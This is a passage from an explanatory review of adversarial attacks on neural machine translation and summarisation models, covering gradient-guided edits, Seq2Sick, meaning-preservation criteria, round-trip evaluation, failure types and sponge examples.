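The type of edit can matter more than whether a gradient guides it. In *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks*, Burnyshev, Kostenok and Zaytsev (2023) found that scrambling letters harmed an English-to-Russian Transformer more, relative to the change in the source, than using gradients to replace tokens.

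### Removing or inserting a chosen word

Ebrahimi and colleagues also designed two attacks with narrower goals. One of them, the controlled attack, removes a chosen word from the translation. The attacker replaces the loss for the whole translation with the loss for that word, so the gradient shows which letters of the source the word depends on. A greedy search then makes the single best edit, recalculates the gradient and repeats, changing at most 20% of the characters.

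In one example, the German source says that a woman named Auguste was taken to a medical institution in Frankfurt in 1901. The model translated her name as "Augustine". After the attack changed "Auguste" to "Afuiguste", the name became "Rutgers" in the translation. The rest of the translation, which wrongly placed the events in France in 1931, did not change.

Here the gradient made a large difference. Ebrahimi and colleagues counted how many character edits a successful attack needed:

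| Source language | Gradient-guided | Random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| French | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| German | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| Czech | 1.5 | 5.3 |

The gradient-guided attack also made about a quarter as many model queries as the random attack in French and German, and a fifth as many in Czech. It took about as long overall because it also has to run a backward pass through the model and sort the scores.

The averages count every case in which the word disappeared, even if the rest of the translation was badly damaged. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore also compared each new translation with an ideal one, in which an unknown-word marker replaces the word and nothing else changes. The gradient-guided attack was clearly better by this measure too. However, the random attacker made its edits without checking how they affected the translation. An attacker without access to the gradient could still test several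 edits at each step and keep the best, which would probably narrow the gap.

In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to replace a chosen word of the translation with another chosen word. This is harder because the new word has to score higher than tens of thousands of others. Ebrahimi and colleagues used beam search, which keeps the five most promising edited sentences at each step instead of one. They ranked candidates by the true loss so far plus the estimated effect of the next edit. This worked better than the ranking in HotFlip, which added up estimates alone.

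To vary the difficulty, they tried to replace a word in the translation with either the model's second choice or its hundredth. Attacks aiming for the second choice could be very precise. Changing "Feministin" to "FbeminisMin" turned "feminist" into "ruin" and left the rest of the translation unchanged. Attacks aiming for the hundredth choice succeeded less than a tenth as often and needed much heavier editing. To turn "competition" into "throwaway", the attack changed "Wettbewerb" to "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt", which no German reader would recognise.

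### How Seq2Sick changes several words together

A greedy attack makes one edit at a time, so it can miss edits that only work in combination. *Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi et al., 2018) instead adjusts the vectors of all the source words together. It searches for changes such that the model's output meets the attacker's goal, few words change, and every changed vector belongs to a real word.

They defined two goals. A non-overlapping attack tries to change every word of the output. At each output position t, the model gives every word y in its vocabulary a score zₜ(y), and writes the word with the highest score (ignoring beam search). If sₜ is the word that the model originally wrote there, the loss to minimise is

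L = Σₜ max(−ε, zₜ(sₜ) − max over y ≠ sₜ of zₜ(y))

Suppose the original word scores 5 and its best rival scores 3. The term for that position is 2, and the attacker tries to reduce it. The term becomes negative when the rival outscores the original word, and stops falling when the rival is ahead by the margin ε. A loss with this kind of floor is called a hinge loss. Once a position reaches the floor, pushing further there doesn't reduce the loss, so the attack concentrates on the other positions.

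A targeted keyword attack tries to make every word in a chosen set K appear somewhere in the output. The loss for a single keyword k is

L = minₜ max(−ε, max over y ≠ k of zₜ(y) − zₜ(k))

The difference is how far the keyword's score trails that of the best other word at position t. The minimum over t means the attack works on whichever position is easiest. If "arrest" trails by 4 points at one position, 1.5 at the next and 6 at the one after, the loss is 1.5.

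With several keywords, the method adds up their losses, but two keywords can collide at the same position. "Police" and "arrest", for example, might both be easiest to place at a position that can hold only one of them. Cheng and colleagues therefore apply a mask. Once any keyword has the top score at a position, the mask makes the loss there infinite for the remaining keywords, so they have to be placed elsewhere.

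To limit the number of changed words, the method adds a penalty called group lasso, the sum of the lengths of all the changes:

R = Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖

The more common penalty, the sum of squared lengths, shrinks every change in proportion to its size. This rarely reduces a change to zero, so nearly every word would end up altered. Group lasso shortens each change by a fixed amount at every step and sets any change already shorter than that to zero, so only the words that contribute enough to the attack stay altered.

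Finally, the edited source must consist of real words. Seq2Sick moves every vector back to the nearest real word after each step, which is called projection, and adds a penalty for straying far from real words between projections. Cheng and colleagues also tried letting the vectors move freely and exchanging each one for the nearest word only at the end. This failed on all 100 sentences they tried, because the final vectors were too far from any word.

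### Seq2Sick's results

Cheng and colleagues tested the method on two recurrent models that read whole words, one that wrote headlines for news sentences and one that translated from English to German. This table gives the results for translation and for Gigaword, the largest of their three summarisation test sets. The keywords were random words from the output vocabulary, excluding very common ones such as "the".

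| Goal | Summaries: success | Words changed (of 30.1) | Translations: success | Words changed (of 11.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No overlap | 86.0% | 2.2 | 89.4% | 3.5 |
| One keyword | 99.8% | 2.0 | 100.0% | 1.8 |
| Two keywords | 96.5% | 5.0 | 91.0% | 4.0 |
| Three keywords | 43.0% | 8.9 | 69.6% | 5.3 |

On the other two summarisation sets, the non-overlapping attack succeeded on 84% and 85% of sentences after changing 2.5 and 2.9 words.

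Inserting one keyword was easy, but inserting three into a translation required changing almost half the words of the average source sentence, which more or less makes it a new sentence. Inserting three into a summary was even harder, probably because summaries are so short. The original summaries in the paper's examples have five to nine words, so three keywords would take up at least a third of the output.

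Cheng and colleagues report success rates of 84% to 86% for non-overlapping attacks, but they counted an attack as successful if the old and new outputs had different words at every position. In one of their examples, the summary "asia 's leaders are a man of the world" became "a vision for the world". This counts as a success although both summaries contain "a", "the" and "world", because those words are in different positions. A summary that only gained a word at the front would usually count too. The rate of outputs that share no words with the original must therefore be lower, though the paper doesn't give it.

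Some successful keyword attacks are less alarming than they sound. To get "police arrest" into a summary about food shortages in North Korea, the attack changed "north korea is entering its fourth winter" to "north detectives is apprehended its fourth winter". The model's output, "north police arrest fourth winter of food shortages", was a reasonable summary of a source that now mentioned detectives and apprehending. Cheng and colleagues noticed that the inserted words tended to appear with the keywords in the training data. Despite the successful attacks, they concluded that text generators are harder to attack than image classifiers.

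The translator was probably easy to attack because it was trained on parliamentary debates, web pages and news commentary, while the test sentences were short and simple, such as "A child is splashing in the water". Even before the attack, its translation of that sentence left out the splashing.

### The same search on Transformers

Seq2Sick was less successful against Transformers. Cheng and colleagues report that its success rate with one keyword was 17% lower on a Transformer that reads subword tokens. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation* (Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues, 2023) reports that Seq2Sick inserted the word for "war" into 87% of French translations but only 27% of German ones.

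The same paper presents an improved attack that succeeded in 99% and 84% of cases. A small step often leaves a vector closest to the word it started from, so projecting it after every step can undo all progress. The improved attack instead keeps the unprojected vector and continues moving it until the nearest words form a sentence that it has not tried before. It also measures the distance between words with vectors from a language model, which reflect meaning better than the translator's own. It took about 8 seconds per sentence to insert the French word, compared with 38 for Seq2Sick.

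In *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran Seq2Sick on an English-to-Chinese Transformer, and 59% of its attacks succeeded. But in 44% of those successes, the attack had added an English word for the target keyword to the source sentence, so the keyword belonged in the translation. If these cases aren't counted as successes, the success rate drops to about 33%.

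They then rule out this shortcut by requiring the attacker to remove the translation of a chosen source word from the output without changing that word. An attack succeeds only if the output contains none of the word's translations in a bilingual dictionary.

| Attack | Success | Share of source changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random replacement | 10.6% | 32.1% |
| Greedy gradient substitution, as in Wallace and colleagues | 34.5% | 6.9% |
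| Seq2Sick, adapted to the new goal | 47.2% | 14.6% |
| Wu and colleagues' own method | 72.9% | 12.2% |

Greedy substitution succeeded three times as often as random replacement while changing about a fifth as much of the source. This agrees with the results of the 2018 controlled attacks. The methods that adjust the whole sentence at once did better than greedy substitution but made about twice as many changes.

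Wu and colleagues' method keeps a probability for every token at every position it may edit, and uses the gradient to adjust all the probabilities together. It uses two language models to favour fluent sentences. It then samples up to 100 edited versions and stops at the first that works. On average it queried the translator about 30 times per successful attack, while random replacement had one try. Some of the difference between 10.6% and 72.9% therefore comes from the extra attempts.

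## When is a changed translation the model's fault?

If an edit changes what the source means, the translation should change too. An attacker who turns "he's very adversarial" into "he's very friendly" and gets a different translation has not found a fault in the model. Michel and colleagues, who give this example, proposed that an attack should count only if it preserves the meaning of the source and destroys the meaning of the translation. By that standard, swapping letters was the best of the three attacks they compared. Replacing words freely damaged the translation somewhat more, but it changed the source about twice as much as swapping letters.

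### One number for both changes

The criterion needs a score s for how similar two sentences are, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Let x be the source, x′ the edited source, and y the human reference translation. Let t and t′ be the model's translations of x and x′. The damage to the translation is the relative decrease in its similarity to the reference:

d = (s(y, t) − s(y, t′)) / s(y, t)

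If t′ is as good as t or better, d is 0. A translation whose score falls from 0.60 to 0.45 has d = 0.25, and so does one whose score falls from 0.40 to 0.30. Michel and colleagues chose a relative measure because French-to-English translations start with higher scores than Czech-to-English ones, so their scores can fall further.

The success of an attack is the sum

S = s(x, x′) + d

and the attack succeeds if S is above 1. This happens exactly when d is greater than 1 − s(x, x′), which means that the translation has lost more of its similarity than the source has.

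Michel and colleagues give two examples of attacks on a French-to-English model, using chrF as the similarity score. In the first, the French sentence means that some people reinvest money directly in more lawsuits. The model translated it poorly even before the attack, as "They direct it directly by engaging more cases". The attack changed "Ils" to "Ilss", "directement" to "dierctement" and "engageant" to "engagaent", and the model then output only "de plus". The source similarity is 0.81 and the relative decrease is 0.84, which add up to an S of 1.65, so the attack succeeds.

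In the second example, the attack changed "C'était en Juillet 1969" to "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969". The translation went from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969". The source similarity is 0.54 and the relative decrease is 0, so S is 0.54 and the attack fails.

That second verdict looks wrong. A French reader would still recognise July in "Jiullet", but the model lost the month. The source similarity is low only because the sentence is so short that two swaps disturb much of it. The decrease is zero by coincidence. The reference is "This is from July, 1969". The original translation began with "This was", but the damaged one begins with "This is", like the reference, and this gain in chrF makes up for the loss of "July".

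### Which score agrees with people?

The criterion works with any similarity score, so Michel and colleagues tested which score agrees best with human judgment. They collected 900 pairs of an original and an edited French sentence, 300 from each of their three attacks, with one, two or three words changed. They also collected 1,200 pairs of an English reference and a machine translation, 900 of them translations of edited sentences. Raters scored each pair from 0 (completely different, or one sentence is meaningless) to 5 (same meaning, and both well formed). Two people rated each pair, and a third settled any disagreement.

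The table gives the correlation between the human ratings and each of three automatic scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement. METEOR is an older score that matches words between two sentences, counting shared stems and synonyms as matches.

| Sentences compared | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French originals and edits | 0.415 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
| English references and translations | 0.357 | 0.478 | 0.497 |

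ChrF did best in both languages, though its lead over METEOR in English was not statistically significant. METEOR has more word lists for English than for French. BLEU counts a misspelled word as a complete mismatch, which is a serious disadvantage when a third of the French edits are swapped letters.

Even a correlation of 0.586 means that chrF accounts for only about a third of the variation in the ratings (0.586² ≈ 0.34). For the French pairs with swapped letters, the correlation was 0.383, compared with about 0.60 for both kinds of word replacement. It may be lower partly because the raters gave most of the swapped sentences similar ratings, which would leave little variation for any score to predict.

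### Three attacks compared

All three attacks use the gradient to choose up to three replacements in a sentence, but they differ in which replacements they allow. The unconstrained attack can use any word in the vocabulary. The nearest-neighbour attack can use only the ten words whose vectors are closest to the original word's. The swap attack can only exchange letters inside a word, or repeat the last letter if that fails, and the result must not be a word the model knows.

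Given "Pourquoi faire cela ?" (why do this?), the unconstrained attack replaced "Pourquoi" with "construisant" (building), and the nearest-neighbour attack replaced it with "interrogez" (interrogate). Neither sentence still asks why. These are the average results on a recurrent French-to-English model that reads whole words:

| Attack | Source similarity | Relative decrease | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
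| Swapped letters | 0.87 | 0.24 | 1.10 |
| Any word | 0.74 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| Ten nearest words | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.93 |

The unconstrained attack did the most damage to the translations, about 8% more than the swaps, but it changed the source about twice as much. Michel and colleagues ran the same comparison on twelve models, and only the swaps scored above 1 on all of them, with sums between 1.03 and 1.10. The other two attacks scored between 0.91 and 1.01.

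These margins are narrow, and chrF is biased toward swaps because a swap keeps most of a word's letter sequences, while a perfect synonym may share none of them. When Michel and colleagues measured source similarity with METEOR instead, the nearest-neighbour attack preserved the source better than swaps did in German and Czech, but not in French. Swaps also produce unknown words, which word-based models handle especially badly. On the subword French-to-English model, the damage from swaps fell from 0.24 to 0.20 and the sum fell to 1.08.

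A large drop in BLEU under attack is therefore not enough to show that the model is at fault. Earlier work by Belinkov and Bisk, Ebrahimi and colleagues, and Cheng and colleagues mainly measured the damage to the output. Some of their results easily meet the criterion. A reader can understand a sentence with one letter swap per word, so a model that fails on it is at fault. But nobody could be expected to recover "noise" from "iones", so the collapse of every system on fully scrambled words is weak evidence of a fault.

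### Seq2Sick's examples under the criterion

Cheng and colleagues used only a sentiment classifier to check whether their Seq2Sick attack preserved meaning. The classifier's label changed for 2.2% of 500 attacked news sentences. This is weak evidence that meaning was preserved, because replacing "rebels" with "detectives" changes who did something without changing the sentiment.

Most of their published examples fail the criterion. Three of them aimed to put "police arrest" into a summary. Besides the one about North Korea, where the attack added "detectives" and "apprehended", these were:

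- A report that "congolese rebels" had entered a town became one about "nordic detectives". The new summary began "nordic police arrest".
- A report that President Yeltsin was at home "nursing a respiratory infection" now contained "cops cops respiratory infection". The new summary was "yeltsin stays home after police arrest".

In both cases the output correctly mentions police, because the edited source does too. The arrests are not in the source, so part of each output is a real error. In a translation example, the attack changed "swim trunks jump" to "dog Leon comes" to get "Hund sitzt" (dog sits) into the German. Since the source now mentions a dog, "Hund" belongs in the translation.

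In another example, the source sentence is about President Milosevic ordering most of his army to return to barracks, which means NATO may not attack. The attack replaced a single word, "ordered", with "jean-sebastien", and the summary changed from "milosevic orders army back to barracks" to "nato may not attack kosovo". Without that verb, the edited sentence no longer contains the order, and the new summary covers the rest fairly well.

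The formula would still count this attack as a clear success. Only one word out of more than forty changed, so the source similarity in chrF is roughly 0.95. The new summary has almost nothing in common with the original, so if we use the original as the reference, S is about 1.8. ChrF measures how much of the text changed, which is a poor guide to how much the meaning changed. The harmless misspelling of "Juillet" lowered the source similarity to 0.54, while the loss of the main verb here lowers it only to about 0.95.

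One example comes closer to a real failure. The attack changed "flooding on the yangtze river remains serious" to "flooding that the yangtze river becomes serious". The changed input is less grammatical but still says that the flooding is serious. The summary, however, changed from "floods on yangtze river continue" to "flooding in water recedes in river".

### Are Transformers more robust than recurrent networks?

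Researchers have disagreed about whether Transformers withstand attacks better than LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, then the most common recurrent design). Cheng and colleagues thought they did, because the Seq2Sick attack succeeded less often on a Transformer. Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*, agreed after two tests on 200 sentence pairs. In the first, they tried to make a keyword appear in the translation by changing at most three words, which worked for 27.5% of sentences with the LSTM and 10.5% with the Transformer. In the second, they replaced one word per sentence with a common misspelling. The LSTM's score fell from 25.1 to 13.4 BLEU (a 46% loss), and the Transformer's fell from 34.9 to 26.0 (a 25% loss).

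However, the two models were trained differently. Hsieh and colleagues trained the LSTM on 453,000 sentence pairs, but used a public Transformer that matched the results of Vaswani and colleagues, who trained on about 4.5 million pairs. Training on ten times as much text probably exposes a model to many more rare words and misspellings, whatever its architecture.

They also attacked programs that label restaurant reviews as positive or negative. This comparison was fairer because it included a small attention-based model without pretraining. The results were mixed. Replacing the most important word fooled the LSTM on 79% of reviews and the attention-based model on 53%, but replacing the word that received the least attention fooled the LSTM on 16% and the attention-based model on 32%.

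Michel and colleagues trained both types of translator on the same TED talks. The table gives the average relative decrease in chrF across three source languages, for word-based and subword models together:

| Attack | LSTM | Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any word | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Swapped letters | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Ten nearest words | 0.16 | 0.19 |

They drew attention to the last row, where Transformers did worse, and left the cause open. It may be partly because each model has its own word vectors, and so its own list of nearest words. The nearest-neighbour attacks on Transformers also changed the source slightly more (a similarity of 0.76, compared with 0.78). Transformers did slightly better in the other two rows. With equal training data, the differences are small and depend on the type of edit, so most of the Transformer's large advantage in Hsieh and colleagues' translation tests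 probably came from its training.

### Sensitivity to small errors

When the edits are ordinary typing errors, researchers can often assume that the meaning survives and measure only the translations. Niu, Mathur and colleagues (2020) did this in *Evaluating Robustness to Input Perturbations for Neural Machine Translation*, with misspellings in 10% of words and with changes of capitalisation. When they changed "tuntuu" (seems) to "tumtuu" in a Finnish sentence that means "It certainly seems probable", the model wrote "It will probably darken quite probably", probably because "tumtuu" looks like "tummuu", the Finnish for "darkens".

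Their robustness measure is the quality of the noisy translation divided by the quality of the clean one, which equals 1 − d if quality has fallen. Suppose noise lowers one model from 40 to 38 BLEU and leaves another at 37. The first has a robustness of 0.95 and the second 1, but the first is still the better choice for noisy text. The ratio therefore measures how sensitive a model is to noise, not how useful it is.

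Niu and colleagues also proposed consistency, a measure that needs no reference translation. It is the similarity between the model's translations of the clean and noisy versions of a sentence. If the two translations are the same, the model has lost no quality, but it may also have lost none if they differ, since "likely" and "probable" can be equally good. In their experiments, consistency correlated with their reference-based measure at 0.91 to 0.98 within each language pair, so it is a reasonable substitute when the test sentences have no reference translations.

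Later researchers have adapted both measures. *Pseudo-Label Training and Model Inertia in Neural Machine Translation* (2023) calculates robustness with BLEURT, a neural score that can recognise synonyms, and takes the difference between the two scores instead of the ratio. *Machine Translation Robustness to Natural Asemantic Variation* (2022) applies consistency to whole sentences that express the same meaning in different ways, and a model scores higher if it translates them similarly.

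Michel and colleagues' approach is also still used for deliberate attacks. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025), which attacks the Baidu, Alibaba and Google translators, reports the relative decrease in BLEU and chrF and a separate score for similarity of meaning.

### Translating back again

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, object to using the old reference at all. In one of their examples, replacing a word in a Chinese sentence changed its meaning from "new technologies" having promoted development in Asia, Europe and America to "high-level leadership" having done so. The model translated the new sentence about as well as the old one, but the translation's BLEU score against the old reference fell from 39.2 to 2.9, a relative decrease of 0.93. The two Chinese sentences had a BLEU similarity of 0.61,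 so Michel and colleagues' formula, with BLEU in place of chrF, gives 1.54, which wrongly classifies a correct translation as the model's fault.

Using the old reference can also hide an error. In October 2020, Google Translate gave the same Chinese translation for "John Biden just win the election" and "John Biden just lost the election". The second translation is badly wrong, but it still matches the reference for the first sentence, so d is 0.

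Their solution is round-trip translation. The model under attack translates the source, and a second model translates the result back. Let x̂ and x̂′ be what comes back from the original and edited sentences. The effect of the attack is

E = s(x, x̂) − s(x′, x̂′)

This measure compares each sentence with its reconstruction, so it needs no reference translation of the edited sentence. In the election example, "lost" should come back as "won", which would reveal the error. Zhang and colleagues used the measure on a recurrent model and a Transformer trained on the same 1.25 million sentence pairs. Their strongest attack, which replaced 20% of the words, reduced the reconstruction score by 94% for the recurrent model and 96% for the Transformer. A simpler attack with random replacements reduced it by 43% and 49%. These results are more evidence that the Transformer's design did not protect it,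 at least against word replacement.

Round trips do not suit typing errors, because when a model corrects a misspelling, the sentence that comes back differs from the source. They can also give a perfect score to a translator that copies its input unchanged, if the second model copies it too. One of Belinkov and Bisk's systems did mostly copy text it couldn't translate.

The error can also come from the second model. In *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation*, Lai, Yang and colleagues (2022) show a Chinese sentence in which an edit replaced "huge" with "light". The first model translated the edited sentence well, but the second mistranslated it back into Chinese. To find such cases, they also translate the first model's output, t′, into the source language and back. They attribute the error to the first model only if the source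 comes back badly and t′ comes back nearly intact. In their experiments, this check removed about 10% of the supposed attacks.

The check can also miss a fault in the model being tested, because its last step uses that model again. If the model makes another mistake in that step, t′ comes back damaged and the check wrongly rejects a real attack. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

All of these tests still depend on a similarity score, and even scores designed to compare meaning can miss a reversal. Cao, Li and colleagues (2020), in *SemMT*, tried Sentence-BERT, a neural network made for this purpose. It gave a similarity of 40% to two sentences that differed in "include" and "exclude", but 93% to two that differed in "at least" and "at most". They therefore converted statements about quantity and logic into formal patterns that a program can compare exactly. Such statements occurred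 in 17% of the 3.7 million sentences they examined. Using round trips and these patterns, they found 213 errors in Google Translate, compared with 173 using other similarity scores. In one, the English source said that the share of children with symptoms who died of COVID-19 was "30 times less" than among the middle-aged, but the Chinese translation said it was 30 times as high.

### Dropping the requirement to preserve meaning

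Two papers from 2026 avoid the problem by scoring the translation of each new text on its own. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues, 2026) starts from a real sentence and uses gradients to replace its words until it is hard to translate. "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today" became "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today". These sentences mean different things, so their translations should differ. The average score from xCOMET, which can rate a translation without a reference, fell from 0.93 to 0.82. Ratings from 13 multilingual participants confirmed that the translations were worse.

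This approach finds texts that are hard to translate, which makes it useful for building tests. It does not measure whether a small change breaks a good translation, and it relies heavily on the automatic score. Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, show how misleading this reliance can be. They trained a language model to rewrite English texts to make them harder to translate, with only a loose requirement to stay close to the original meaning. When they rewarded it for lowering a version of COMET, the average COMET score fell from 0.63 to 0.48. When they rewarded it for lowering Sentinel, which predicts difficulty from the source alone, Sentinel fell but COMET rose slightly, to 0.66. Human raters did find that the rewrites trained against COMET made translations worse, even into German, although the training had used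 only Italian.

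## How does a generator's failure differ from a classifier's wrong label?

A classifier fails by choosing the wrong label from a fixed list. A translator or other generator has no such list, so its errors range from a changed article, such as "a" for "the", to a greeting translated as a threat. An attacker can also make it produce far too much text, which wastes time and electricity.

### One choice or a chain of choices

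A classifier computes a probability p(c | x) for each label c on its list and outputs the most probable one. The list is usually short; for example, the two standard image tests that Cheng and colleagues mention have 10 and 1,000 labels. If an edit preserves the input's meaning but changes the classifier's output from a correct label to a different one, the classifier has made an error.

A translator makes a choice like this for every word it writes, picking from its whole vocabulary, and each choice depends on the earlier ones. With a vocabulary of V words, there are V^T possible outputs of T words, which is about 6 × 10⁴⁴ for a vocabulary of 30,000 and an output of ten words.

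A large language model is still a generator when its task is classification. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* gives the example of a model that has to choose one of six emotions, including "Joy", and answers "Happy", which isn't on the list.

An invented example shows how one error leads to another. The German for "The doctor will call on Monday" is "Der Arzt ruft am Montag an", with the verb split into "ruft" early in the sentence and "an" at the end. Suppose that misspelling "call" as "clal" makes the model more likely to write "klagt" (sues), which needs no "an". For simplicity, suppose also that these are the only two possible verbs and that the other words are certain.

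| Probability | Clean source | Misspelled source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "ruft" | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| "klagt" | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| "an" at the end, after "ruft" | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| "an" at the end, after "klagt" | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| "an" at the end, overall | 0.86 | 0.39 |

The last row for the misspelled source is 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.02 ≈ 0.39. The misspelling doesn't directly affect the choice of the last word, since the third and fourth rows are the same in both columns. It more than halves the chance of "an" only by changing the model's earlier choice. Beam search doesn't help here, because the correct sentence has a probability of 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38, while the one with "klagt" and no "an" has 0.60 × 0.98 ≈ 0.59.

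A classifier with a 2% error rate mislabels 2% of its inputs, but a translator outputs many words per input, so its errors add up. With a 2% chance of error at each word, it makes at least one error in 33% of its 20-word sentences (1 − 0.98²⁰), if the errors are independent. In practice, one error makes others more likely, so the errors are concentrated in fewer sentences, with more errors in each.

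### Why a changed output is not enough

An attacker can nearly always change something in a translation. Cheng and colleagues left out attacks that aim only to change the output, because their method would succeed every time. They report that the earlier HotFlip method could change 98.8% of translations and 76.2% of summaries by editing one word.

Such a success may mean very little. The new output might only have "a" in place of "the", or be an equally good translation, such as "Der Arzt wird am Montag anrufen" in the example above. A test therefore has to measure how much worse the new output is.

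One way to measure a generator's failure is by how much similarity to a reference translation is lost, as Michel and colleagues did. Ebrahimi and colleagues instead set a threshold for their attack that removes one word from the translation. The attack succeeds if the new translation's BLEU similarity to the original translation is at least a share α of what an ideal attack would leave. If α is high, the rest of the translation must stay almost intact. If it is low, attacks that ruin the whole sentence also count.

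Neither measure accounts for harm. Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that translating "good morning" as "attack them" is much worse than translating it as "fish bicycle". BLEU gives both translations the same score because neither keeps any word of the greeting, even though nobody would act on "fish bicycle". A full test also needs people to judge the consequences, as did the raters who flagged catastrophic errors in the 2020 robustness contest.

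### Are generators intrinsically more robust?

Cheng and colleagues concluded from their Seq2Sick attacks that sequence-to-sequence models are "intrinsically more robust" than image classifiers. They gave two reasons:

- The input is discrete. An attacker can change every pixel of an image by an invisible amount, but has to replace whole words or letters in a text, and a person can see the difference.
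- The output space is almost infinite. If we treat every possible sentence as a label, an attacker who wants one particular label has to find it among an enormous number of others.

The first reason distinguishes text from images rather than generators from classifiers, because text classifiers also have discrete inputs. HotFlip changed a news story's label by altering a single letter. Visible edits protect people only if somebody reads the source and finds the edit suspicious, and a swapped pair of letters looks like an ordinary typing error.

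The second reason depends on the attacker's goal. This table counts the ten-word outputs that would satisfy three different goals, again with a vocabulary of 30,000:

| Goal | Outputs that succeed | Share of all outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One exact sentence | 1 | 1 in 6 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Any output with a chosen word in it | about 2 × 10⁴¹ | about 1 in 3,000 |
| Any output except the original | all but 1 | nearly 100% |

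These shares are not success rates, because the model gives almost every possible output a negligible probability. But they show that a huge output space protects only against the first goal and gives an attacker who just wants a bad translation more ways to succeed.

The Seq2Sick attack made one chosen keyword appear in nearly every output, but it succeeded much less often with three. Cheng and colleagues did not try to force an exact sentence, but doing so is plausibly very hard, since every word has to be right and, as they note, a model may be unable to produce some sentences at all.

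However, an attacker rarely needs an exact sentence. Cheng and colleagues give the example "policeman helps protesters to keep the assembly in order", where replacing one word of the German translation, "hilft" (helps), with "verhaftet" (arrests) is enough to change the meaning. Their argument holds for attacks that force a whole sentence, but it offers little reassurance about attacks that degrade a translation or produce a single harmful word.

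### Six ways for a translation to go wrong

The German sentence "Der Arzt ruft am Montag nicht an" means "The doctor will not call on Monday". The invented translations below illustrate six kinds of failure. The last column shows whether a reader who knows English but no German would notice the error.

| Failure | Output | Noticeable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong word | The lawyer will not call on Monday. | No |
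| Omission | The doctor will not call. | No |
| Copied source | The Arzt will not call on Monday. | Yes |
| Repetition | The doctor will not call on Monday, on Monday, on Monday. | Yes |
| Wrong language | Le médecin n'appellera pas lundi. | Yes |
| Reversed meaning | The doctor will call on Monday. | No |

Ebrahimi and colleagues deliberately made a translation model produce a wrong word. Their German source introduces Dr. Bob Childs as a violin maker and psychotherapist. When they changed "Psychotherapeut" to "Psy6hothearpeiut", the model called him a psychopath. The translation was already poor, as it had called him a "wizard maker", but "psychopath" is the error that could hurt him.

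Omissions also happen without an attack. For example, the translator that Cheng and colleagues tested left out the detail that a child was splashing. Copying and repetition occurred when Belinkov and Bisk gave their systems the scrambled paragraph about Cambridge University. Output in the wrong language is mainly a risk for multilingual models and large language models, because a model trained on one language pair has learned to write only one language.

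A reversed meaning often starts as a wrong word or an omission, as when Google Translate rendered a misspelled "on" as a negation. Reversal deserves its own category because a small change does so much damage. Ebrahimi and colleagues note that an attacker could try to reverse the meaning by removing words such as "not", "joked" or "kidding" from the translation.

These failures can also combine. In the extreme case the output is a fluent text that has nothing to do with the source.

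### Errors that read well

In all the failures a reader would miss, the output is normal English. A decoder learns from its training text which words usually follow which, so it can write a plausible sentence even with little usable information from the source. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn (2017) found that neural systems translating texts unlike their training data could sacrifice adequacy (faithfulness to the source) entirely for fluency.

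In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker because of a fluent mistranslation. Inquirer's *Mistranslated 'good morning' FB post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017) summarises the account in the newspaper Haaretz. The man had posted a photo on Facebook of himself leaning against a bulldozer at the Israeli settlement where he worked. He had written "good morning" in Arabic, which Facebook's software translated as "attack them". Police confirmed that they had mistakenly arrested a Palestinian on suspicion of incitement and then released him, but would neither confirm nor deny the other details.

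The photo made the false translation more believable. According to The Forward's *Palestinian Arrested After Facebook Translates ‘Good Morning’ As ‘Attack Them’*, the bulldozer in it especially worried the police because Palestinian attackers had used such vehicles before. Gizmodo reports that no Arabic-speaking officer saw the post before the arrest, and that the police released the man after several hours.

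The Hebrew translation was "attack them" and the English one was "hurt them", so an officer who compared the two would have found what looked like confirmation. Someone who can read a post can overrule a classifier that wrongly labels it a threat, but these officers had nothing to check the translation against.

The cause of the error is uncertain. Ebrahimi and colleagues write that the software mistook the Arabic word for another that differs by one character. The Arabic speakers whom Haaretz consulted explained it slightly differently, saying that the software's transliteration was not a real word but could look like the verb "to hurt". The translator was probably neural, since IBTimes UK's *Palestinian arrested by Israeli police after Facebook mistranslated his 'good morning' post* notes that Facebook had announced its switch to neural translation that August. Nobody had attacked the system,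 and the source text was an ordinary greeting.

### Sponge examples

An image classifier usually does the same calculations for every image. A translator runs its decoder once for every token it writes, so some inputs require much more computation than others, and an attacker can search for the ones that require the most. Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Sponge Examples*, named such inputs after sponges because they soak up energy.

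The search is a genetic algorithm. It starts with a pool of random strings of a fixed length, runs the model on each, and keeps the tenth that require the most computation. It joins the left part of one surviving string to the right part of another, makes some random changes, and repeats. The attacker can measure computation by timing the replies, so the method also works as a black-box attack.

The resulting strings take a lot of computation to process, partly because they split into many tokens. "Athazagoraphobia" has 16 letters and makes 4 tokens. With one typing error it makes 7, and the 16 characters "A/h/z/g/r/p/p/i/" make 16. The strings also lead to long outputs. Each new output token requires another run of the decoder over all the source tokens and the output so far, so computation grows faster than the length.

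Shumailov and colleagues tested four public translators with inputs of length 15, using information from inside the models to search for sponge examples. These took 23 to 26 times as long to translate as natural text on three of the translators and 4 times as long on the fourth. Random strings took 1.2 to 2.5 times as long as natural text.

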